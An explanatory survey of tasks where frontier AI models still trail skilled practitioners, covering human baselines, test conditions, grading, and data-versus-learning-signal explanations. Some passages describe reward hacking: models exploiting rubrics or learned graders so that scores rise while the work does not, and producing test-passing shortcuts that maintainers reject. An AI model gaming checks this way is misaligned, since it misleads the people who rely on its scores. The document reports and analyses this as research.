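# Tasks where frontier models remain below skilled human practitioners

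## What it means for a model to fall short of a skilled person

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. As of December 2026, such models prove open theorems and write most of the code at the companies that develop them, but professionals still get better results in some other kinds of work. Researchers study the difference by giving a model and a group of people the same tasks. The people's result is the human baseline, and there is a gap where the model scores below it.

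The size of the gap between a model and skilled people, and sometimes which side is ahead, depends on who the people were, what tools and time each side had, whether unfinished work earned partial credit, and who graded the work. These choices have to be clear before anyone can ask what causes a gap.

### How developers build the models and put them to work

A frontier model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in stages; programmers don't set them by hand.

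In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is a learning signal, which is information used in training about which outputs were better. People can supply it by saying which answer they prefer, or a computer can supply it when the answer is checkable, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests.

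Long jobs take more than one reply, so models do them as agents. An agent works in steps, using tools and seeing the results, until it finishes the task. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness also has to manage the context window, which is the amount of text and other input the model can take into account at once, because a long job soon produces more than fits.

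Testing an agent always means testing its harness too, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic develops the Claude models). A low score may therefore be due to the harness, which can be too restrictive as well as too crude. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes an example from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. The benchmark's developers at first gave agents one hour in total and little of the relevant software. They later extended the time considerably and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the short time limit, at least, was not the main problem.

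### Which people

"Human performance" can mean the performance of a typical member of the public, a typical skilled practitioner (someone who does the work for a living), or the best expert the researchers could find. It can also mean a result that no single person achieved.

ARC Prize, a foundation that makes puzzles for testing how well people and machines cope with novelty, has used more than one human baseline. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks in the foundation's first set of puzzles, and that at least one of the ten workers who tried each task solved it in 99% of cases. A model that scored 80% would be well above the first figure and well below the second. For the later ARC-AGI-3, a series of small games without instructions, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members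 of the public. ARC Prize calls the series 100% solvable by humans because at least two people beat each game, though the share of players who did so ranged from two out of 14 in one game to ten out of ten in another. It also changed its standard for efficient play from the second-best player on each level to the median player, partly because one lucky run could set the standard for everyone.

To compare AI agents with professionals, METR, a research group in Berkeley, hires people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, since they come to each task with little background. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. Knowing the project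 may matter more than talent. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* points to an experiment in METR's 2025 paper, on issues from one of the group's own code repositories, in which outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained the code. The models' results there fitted METR's general findings only when the models were compared with the outsiders. The experiment covered only a handful of issues in one repository, but a gap that large could put a model ahead of the outsiders and behind the maintainers.

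*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, sets a high human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the fields of their tasks, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two people attempt each task. The best attempt became the baseline. This kind of baseline rises as researchers add people, even if the newcomers are no more skilled. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a more extreme case, a 2025 competition in which around forty strong mathematicians, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to work on 23 very hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team's 19% but less than the roughly 35% solved by at least one team. Epoch AI estimated a fair human baseline at 20–30%, because pooling gave the humans up to eight tries at each problem and the model only one, while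 the average team lacked experts in some of the fields.

### What each side may use, and for how long

Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors got 22% without reference materials, and doctors with textbooks and internet search got 36%. *"Better than doctors"* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, notes TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle such cases in real hospitals. The study therefore supports a claim about generalists, and the size of the system's lead depends on whether they could use reference materials.

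Whether a model falls short of a skilled person can depend on how long both have to work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's comparison of agents and human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those were older models, and the pattern may not hold for current ones, but a two-hour test would not have shown it.

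Human baselines also depend on how hard the testers try. In another essay, Epoch AI suspects that the pay scheme for testers encouraged quick guesses and giving up early, because moving on to another task earned more. That lowers the baseline and makes the model look better by comparison. The choice of average also has a small effect. METR combines several people's completion times with a geometric mean, and an arithmetic mean would make the times about 25% longer.

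People and AI systems can be compared fairly. *TasteVal* gave both the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write the code, and barred the people from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This isolates the judgement being tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the human participants' fields of expertise, their tools, the time they had, and any important difference between the human and AI tests. Readers need these facts to interpret a human baseline.

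### Finished work, partial credit and the grader

Binary completion is the share of tasks a model finishes in full. A partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes, so a job that is nine-tenths done scores 0.9. Partial scores reflect progress that binary completion misses, but they can make work look more useful than it is, since a contract with one wrong clause or a program that crashes at the last step may be useless to the client.

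Code, another AI model or people can grade a model's work. Code is cheap and consistent but rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. AI models can grade open-ended work, but their grades need checking against human judgement. Human experts are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive, and their grades depend on what they look at. In two benchmarks of paid work, experts compare human and AI work, and Brand and Burnham found little information on whether these experts judge as a paying customer would or by surface impressions.

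A model's score also depends on whether ties count as successes. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of office tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026. Judges preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of cases and called a tie in 14%, so it scores 60% if only wins count and 74% if ties count too.

A model can also fall short by being inconsistent. An agent that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. A practitioner who sometimes fails usually knows which job went badly, and a success rate alone doesn't measure that.

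### An invented example

Suppose researchers plant ten faults in each of 100 spreadsheets, so they have a complete answer key. They give them to members of the public, to accountants who repair spreadsheets for a living, and to one AI model. All the figures below are made up.

| Who repairs the spreadsheets | Spreadsheets with all ten faults fixed | Share of all faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, one hour each | 10 | 46% |
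| Accountants, one hour each | 50 | 70% |
| Accountants, one day each | 80 | 90% |
| The model, simple harness | 40 | 85% |
| The same model, harness that can recalculate the sheet | 60 | 92% |

The model beats the public on both binary completion and partial score. Against accountants given an hour, the model in its simple harness loses on binary completion, 40% to 50%, but wins on partial score, 85% to 70%. This is because the accountants work carefully but run out of time, so their spreadsheets are either right or half untouched. The model gets to every fault in minutes, but in the spreadsheets it doesn't fully repair, it gets two or three of the ten faults wrong.

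If the accountants have a day, the same model is behind them on both measures. With a better harness that lets it recalculate the spreadsheet and check its own repairs, the same model finishes 60 spreadsheets. It then beats the one-hour accountants on both measures and fixes slightly more faults than the one-day accountants, but still finishes 20 fewer spreadsheets.

The researchers could also count a spreadsheet as solved if any of five accountants solved it, which might raise the one-hour baseline from 50 to 88. They could stop grading against an answer key and ask clients which version they prefer, but the clients might like the model's tidy layout and never check the formulas.

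All of these results would be honest, but they measure different things. For judging whether a skilled practitioner still does better, the most relevant row is the accountants with a normal amount of time, and the most relevant column is finished work. Few clients would ask how a model compares with the public.

### Uneven ability, and why a gap needs a date

An average score can hide large differences in a model's ability across subjects and kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The average of the two, about 45%, is far from both. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged", a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. METR found that models could manage tasks 40 to 100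 times longer in software and research work than in operating a computer by sight.

Unevenness within a field is harder to deal with, because failures occur alongside successes that look much the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues in economic terms that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. In the spreadsheet example, the 60 finished out of 100 are worth far more to a client who can identify them.

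Reported gaps also go out of date. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts scored roughly 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Scores then stalled near the top, partly because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Margondai and colleagues estimate that where models have overtaken experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. Surveys of the field become outdated just as quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used evidence from before December 2025. It listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, but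 within the year AI had proved open theorems.

A claim that models trail people at something is incomplete without the model, the date and the test conditions. A claim that models have caught up can also mislead. Lee points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check, unlike a lot of human work, so a gap can close on a benchmark but remain in actual work.

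### The kinds of work and the rival explanations

The comparison covers seven kinds of work:

- **Novel visual puzzles:** working out the rules of an unfamiliar grid or game from a few examples or by trial.
- **Software and research engineering over several days:** here the usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.
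- **Paid creative and technical projects:** here it is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges rate the AI's result at least as good as the professional's.
- **Operating desktop and web software:** using programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as an office worker does.
- **Research taste:** choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known.
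- **Literary quality:** writing fiction and other prose that experienced readers value.
- **Finding errors:** noticing what is wrong in a piece of work, including one's own.

Researchers who think that something specific is missing disagree about what it is, and others doubt that anything is:

- **Data:** the training material contains too little of what practitioners see and do on the job.
- **A learning signal:** nobody can score the work cheaply and accurately enough to train on the scores.
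- **Memory:** the model loses track of long work once the record outgrows its context window.
- **Something more basic:** current models lack an ability that more data, better scores or longer memory would not supply.
- **Nothing in particular:** the remaining gaps are ordinary ones, and will close as models go on improving.

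## The view that the missing ingredient is data

Some researchers think today's training methods would be good enough for most professional work if models had the right data. The internet has an enormous number of finished papers, programs, contracts and books, but far less of the work behind them, such as dead ends, clients' corrections, hours of spreadsheet work and discarded drafts. Models have therefore learned mostly from results, while skilled practitioners have been through the whole process many times.

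Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, argued for this view in a May 2025 interview with the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Douglas said that even if algorithms stopped improving, the current ones could automate white-collar work "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". Bricken thought this held even if people had to teach the model each task individually, and Douglas agreed, because the salaries at stake far exceed the cost. Douglas also cited a lack of data to explain why robots trail AI programmers. Programmers have GitHub, a site that stores code and the history of its changes, but nobody has a comparable record of people's movements. Both men work for a company that sells AI models, so they have an interest in the answer.

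This view concerns the kind of data models lack as well as the amount. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, separates quantity (more of the same), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (skills that the dataset doesn't yet contain). Its example of poor coverage is a dataset with finished financial models in Excel but no record of anybody building one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related gap in 2024, when he told Patel that most training data was "more like doing single steps at a time".

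### Why a model cannot learn what nobody wrote down

Pretraining breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a text of $N$ tokens, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

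Here $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token $x_t$, given everything before it. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and 0.1 adds about 2.3.

Every term in that sum belongs to a token in the text. Suppose two chemists publish the same recipe, word for word, which says to heat a mixture to 80 °C. One guessed 80 °C on the first try, and the other ruined six batches at 100 °C first. The loss is the same for both recipes, so the model doesn't learn from either one that 100 °C ruins the batch.

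Models can learn more than a text states, because predicting it well often requires working out what produced it. For example, the easiest way to predict the last line of a sum is to do the sum. Evidence of an unwritten step may also appear elsewhere, such as in a forum complaint about the ruined batches. But if a step leaves no trace in any text, next-token training can't recover it, however large the model.

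What people do write down is also skewed toward success. Sungmin Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. Lee argues that models trained on this literature may overestimate how often experiments succeed, and proposes testing this by asking them to predict the results of past clinical trials. Lee hasn't run the test, and concedes that a model may not learn from written accounts of failure what scientists learn from failing.

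### What a published experiment omits

Take an invented but ordinary sentence from a machine-learning paper: "We fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0003, and accuracy rose from 81% to 86%." (An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment.) To write that sentence, the author might have had to know that:

- a learning rate of 0.001 wrecks the model within minutes, and 0.0001 is so slow that it looks like failure;
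- the rate has to start near zero and climb over the first few hundred steps, which is one line in a settings file;
- a bad run has a recognisable look after ten minutes, so there is no need to wait ten hours;
- one run in five collapses for no obvious reason;
- the first result was 93%, which was too good to be true, because some test questions had slipped into the training examples;
- two other ideas came first, of which one failed and the other worked but took too long.

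None of this is secret. The author would tell a colleague most of it over lunch.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, measured how much of this goes missing. Experts had drawn up 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing settings, like the learning rates above, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Liu, Pei and colleagues call this loss of working detail the "Engineering Tax", and the loss of dead ends the "Storytelling Tax". To measure the dead ends, they analyzed 24,008 runs by AI agents on RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Human researchers may waste less.

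Better record-keeping software only partly helps. According to *Procedural Knowledge Libraries* (2025), programs that log experiments save the settings but not all of the researcher's steps or the reasons for them.

### What laboratories collect to fill the hole

The remedy is to record skilled people doing the work. Each record, called an expert demonstration, includes the request, what was on the screen, what the person did, what happened next, and so on to the finished result. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations can use the same loss as pretraining, but the tokens to predict are the expert's actions.

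Several companies pay for such records. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms in China that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task to show how they would draft legal advice or assess a company's profits. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters in the United States were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October, and names Mercor among the firms that sell laboratories access to such people. These prices show what the laboratories expect of the data, but not whether it works.

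Laboratories also collect past work. OpenAI and Handshake AI, a data seller, have asked contractors to upload real files from their jobs together with the original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Including the original request helps, because a finished presentation is easier to understand alongside what the boss asked for. But the request and the finished file don't show the work in between, and may not include the client's rounds of corrections.

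In April 2026 Meta began installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg (2026) reported for *Fortune*. A spokesman told Platformer (*The week that Meta employees became training data*) that the company's models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta hasn't explained whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the attempt is not evidence for or against the view that the missing ingredient is data.

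Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would capture about 300 years of experience. It thinks this would be plenty for a future system that learns as efficiently as a person, but today's methods need far more examples than people do. Many companies would also refuse to take part, because their data sets them apart from competitors.

A supply chain of companies now builds practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thinks this conflicts with the belief that human-like learners are close, because a system that learned as people do wouldn't need so much practice.

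### What the view predicts

If missing data is the cause, gaps should be widest where people record the least of their process. Software fits, since programmers leave behind old versions, bug reports and arguments about proposed changes, and METR's time horizons are much longer there than for operating a computer by sight. Research taste fits too. Forethought notes that coding data is abundant and data showing good taste is scarce. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats training data as one of the two main ingredients of taste, according to futureecon and Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*. (The other is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example.)

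Mathematics is a difficult case for this view. Published proofs leave out false starts about as thoroughly as other papers do, yet models now prove theorems that nobody had managed to prove. A supporter could correctly reply that textbooks are full of worked solutions. They could also correctly reply that a computer can check a proof, but that supports a different explanation, that models do well where results are easy to check. Software fits both explanations, because code is both well recorded and easy to test. The pattern of which tasks models do poorly therefore can't, by itself, show which explanation is right.

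If data is the missing ingredient, gaps should shrink when developers add demonstrations and leave the model's architecture unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this, though they gave a model the missing information directly instead of training on it. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same budget, tried to reproduce results from 15 papers. One had the paper and its code, while the other had a package that also contained working details the paper had left out. The package raised the success rate from 57.4% to 64.4%, with the largest gain on the hardest tasks. This modest improvement is probably overstated, because some of the added details came from experts' checklists and the judge also graded against checklists.

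Giving agents records of earlier failures produced mixed results. On a Rust programming task, the agent with the records was considering the winning strategy within ten minutes, while the agent without them took more than six hours to find it. On a task about speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, the agent with the records led for the first 75 minutes. The agent without them then overtook it with an idea that the leading agent had briefly considered and dropped. The agent with the records had stayed too close to what earlier runs had tried. These are single runs, so they are closer to anecdotes than to measurements.

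There is little evidence from training experiments. Lee cites Toniato and colleagues (2025), who added failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data and got better predictions of reaction outcomes. The result directly supports the view, but in a narrow field. Researchers have run other narrow tests by fine-tuning models on authors' works and on editorial decisions.

In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "targeted training for professional environments" for part of the model's improvement at office work. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional-work tests in the announcement, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also changed the pretraining and the reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much the targeted training contributed.

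### Whether a model can exceed the people it imitates

The main objection is that a model trained on demonstrations can only become as good as the demonstrators. Andrej Karpathy has described current training as "imitation of humans and the data that they've put on the Internet", in an interview that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong foundation. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

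The mathematics partly supports the objection. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often the demonstrators did each thing, mistakes included. If an accountant misses one fault in ten, a perfect copy of the accountant will too. An imperfect copy will also eventually make a mistake the accountant never made, such as deleting the wrong column, and will have no example of how to recover. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Karpathy's complaint that agents are bad at going beyond what exists on the internet.

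For gaps below skilled practitioners, though, the objection is mostly compatible with the data view, because a model that faithfully copied good accountants would be as good as they are. The objection matters when the human baseline is the best of several experts, or when the demonstrators are worse than the people the model has to match.

Imitating many people can also produce better answers than imitating one. Suppose three accountants each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority answer is then right about 90% of the time ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$). A model that has learned from all three and gives their most common answer is equally accurate. This does not correct mistakes that the whole profession makes.

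The more ambitious reply is that imitation is only the first stage. Patel has compared human data to fossil fuels, which got civilisation to the point where it could build something better, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). Douglas explained the mechanism in the May 2025 interview. It is easy to judge whether a website works and people like it, but a model that never finishes a website never gets that feedback. If it could first "pre-train on every screen in America", it would finish some websites, and reinforcement learning could then improve it, even beyond the skill of the people in the recordings if the scores allowed it.

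Forethought expects progress to get harder, but not to stop, once models match the best people. Until then, developers can get good data from experts and from what they have built. After that, somebody or something has to make better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks AI could do this by thinking for longer and by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. This works well for proofs and programs, but it is much less clear how it would work for writing a novel or choosing a research question, where checking the answer may be as hard as producing it.

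## The view that the missing ingredient is a learning signal

Some researchers think that how easily an answer can be checked explains most of the pattern in what models do well and badly. If a computer can score attempts quickly, a model can make millions of them and learn from each score. It can't do this if scoring takes an expert an afternoon or requires waiting ten years for a result. On this view, models became good at writing proofs and programs because those are easy to check, and they will trail practitioners on tasks where nobody can quickly tell which of two pieces of work is better.

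The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the idea its best-known form in 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. By "easy to check" he meant five things:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
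- the result closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

How hard an answer is to check has little to do with how hard it is to find. In Wei's examples, a sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but testing it would take years. Preparation can make checking much easier. With an answer key for a mathematics competition, or thorough tests for a program, checking another attempt takes almost no effort.

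In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy wrote that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. For other tasks, he said, it has to rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from elsewhere. Researchers call these automatic scores verifiable rewards. According to a passage by Karpathy on Simon Willison's Weblog, training on them became a standard new stage in building models during 2025.

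The view was still current in February 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that if models have a fundamental gap, it is most likely in work without a clear score, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a great novel.

### Attempt, score, update

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps. The model attempts a task, choosing one token after another with some randomness, so that two attempts at the same task differ. A program scores the attempt, for example 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts a little more probable and the choices in low-scoring attempts a little less probable. For one attempt, the basic rule, called the policy gradient, is:

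$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strengths of the model's connections and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. The attempt has $T$ tokens. At step $t$ the model saw everything so far, $s_t$, and chose the token $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the connections that makes this choice more probable. $R$ is the score, $b$ is the model's average score on the task, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Laboratories use more elaborate versions of this rule, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes as slight variants.

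Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and passes four times. Its average score is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and each failure gets $-0.25$. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If the model has a good idea at step 40 but fails because of a slip at step 9,000, the update makes the good idea less likely. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, because good ideas appear more often in passes than in failures.

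If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Pretraining doesn't have this problem. An essay from Dwarkesh Podcast compares pretraining with learning from a score, using the phrase "The sky is". In pretraining, the next token in the text is "blue", and the model adjusts toward it at once. With only a score, the model would find out that "halcyon" is wrong, then that "serendipity" is wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

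### How little a pass or fail tells

Information theory puts a ceiling on what one score can teach. It measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a 50% success rate that is exactly 1 bit, the most a pass or fail can carry. At 6% it is $0.06 \times 4.06 + 0.94 \times 0.089$, or about 0.33 bits, and at 1% it is about 0.08. The figure falls because a failure that was almost certain is hardly news. If the task were a single choice, showing the model the right answer would carry $\log_2(1/0.06)$, or about 4.1 bits, which is twelve times as much as the score. This supports Douglas's point that demonstrations have to come first on tasks that a model rarely gets right.

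On a long task, those 0.33 bits have to cover hours of actions. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that late in pretraining, a model can gain about 3 bits from each token, or about 3 million bits from a million tokens. He guesses that an agent might output a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, and a pass or fail at the end gives at most 1 bit for all of them. At a 6% success rate, pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide about nine million times as much information. A month-long project graded the same way would also give the model at most 1 bit.

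Reinforcement learning nevertheless works well. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's figures from early 2026, estimates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before, and tentatively attributes the faster growth to more reinforcement learning. The view would predict this, because METR's tasks are mostly the kind of coding that laboratories concentrate on.

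The likely reason is that the ceiling depends only on the number of bits, not on their relevance to the task. Ord acknowledges this, since much pretraining text is of little use to anybody. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that most of the bits in pretraining help the model predict words that have no bearing on whether a task succeeds, while the few bits in a score are all about success. The essay notes that training a model to predict its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than reinforcement learning, although it provides far more bits. Its author calls the explanation speculative, but that result is hard to explain if only the number of bits matters.

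The same essay accepts that there are few bits, so reinforcement learning can only move a model a short way from where it started. This is enough to turn an occasional success into a regular one, but not to teach a language from nothing. Older game-playing systems, which started from nothing, needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, is now taking the opposite approach. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains without pretraining or human data, according to Sequoia Capital, which has invested in it.

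Ord suspects that reinforcement learning improves models more narrowly than pretraining does. Pretraining on human writing improved thousands of skills that nobody was targeting, whereas reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers choose to score. When DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, the training usually interfered with learning another. If Ord is right, progress on the trades that developers score will do little to improve models at the trades they don't.

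Another question is how much computing reinforcement learning needs. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from giving a finished model 100 times more computing to think with takes 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on this are thin.

### Scores for work that no program can check

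Most professional work has no answer key, so developers use substitutes. All of them are open to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the work doesn't improve.

A rubric is a list of requirements, each worth some points, that a person or another model checks off. It breaks a vague judgement into smaller, easier ones, and it gives partial credit, so a model can still learn from a failed attempt. But it rewards only what is on the list. If a rubric for a business plan gives a point for naming three risks, a model can get the point by naming three trivial ones. A rubric also can't easily give credit for a good idea that its author didn't think of.

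A learned grader is a model trained on examples of human judgement to predict the score a person would give. It can mark millions of attempts at very little cost, but it makes systematic errors that reinforcement learning efficiently exploits. If the grader slightly overrates long answers, answers will get longer. Training longer against a frozen grader can therefore make the work worse while its scores still rise.

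*Sotopia-RL* (2025) describes a careful use of learned graders to train a model to pursue a goal in conversation with somebody who has goals of their own, a skill that no program can check. Its grader scores each remark in the context of the whole conversation instead of giving one score at the end. It scores several things, including whether the speaker learned something and kept the relationship intact. The researchers tested whether the gains were genuine by checking if they depended on one conversation partner or one evaluator. Human judges also rated the trained model above the alternatives.

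A follow-up, *SAVOIR* (2026), changed how the grader divides credit among the remarks, using a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. Five expert raters scored the strategy of its replies at 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for Sotopia-RL. The raters judged only 14 scenarios and agreed moderately, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Human preference, where people say which answer they like better, can provide a learning signal without a written standard. But people can only reward what they notice, and a confident tone is easier to notice than a wrong figure deep in a long document. Raters who couldn't do the job themselves will struggle to tell a good practitioner's work from a fair imitation, and if they can't tell the difference, their preferences no longer provide that signal.

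Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to human preference on different grounds. They call it "prejudgement" because the rater scores an action without seeing its consequences. For example, an expert prejudges a cake recipe by scoring it after reading it rather than after eating the cake. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits the model, because it can never discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They propose grounded rewards instead, signals that come from the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks every step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

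Silver and Sutton are persuasive about the ceiling, but, as with imitation, that ceiling matters little where models are still below skilled practitioners. Grounded rewards also have problems. Many arrive late, as with drug trials, which Silver and Sutton mention as a natural brake on progress. Others at least partly measure the wrong thing. Sales of a novel, for example, come a year after the writing and depend on the cover, the publicity and the author's last book. Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust which signals count, so that people can correct a badly chosen reward. This brings back some human judgement, though much less of it.

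Even an automatic check can miss most of what a professional cares about. METR found that project maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests that a pass-or-fail check may not distinguish a sound general method from a shortcut suited to one type of problem. Because a model finds shortcuts more often than sound methods, training makes the shortcuts more common. This would explain how a model can win programming contests and still leave obvious bugs in a large program.

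### Whether gaps sort by checkability

If the missing ingredient is a learning signal, the gaps should depend much more on how easy the work is to check than on how difficult people find it. Software has tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. In spring 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that time horizons for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas were about 20 times as long as on METR's mix of tasks. In two such projects, each of which would take one person between 3 and 30 years, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of the work after an hour or two of written guidance. On a research task that depended on finding good ideas, the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

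These results fit the prediction, but the learning signal is only one of the reasons the essay gives for them. Checks that are easy to run help developers train a model, and they also help the model while it works. An agent can write tests, run them, fix what fails and start again, so its bad decisions rarely ruin the project.

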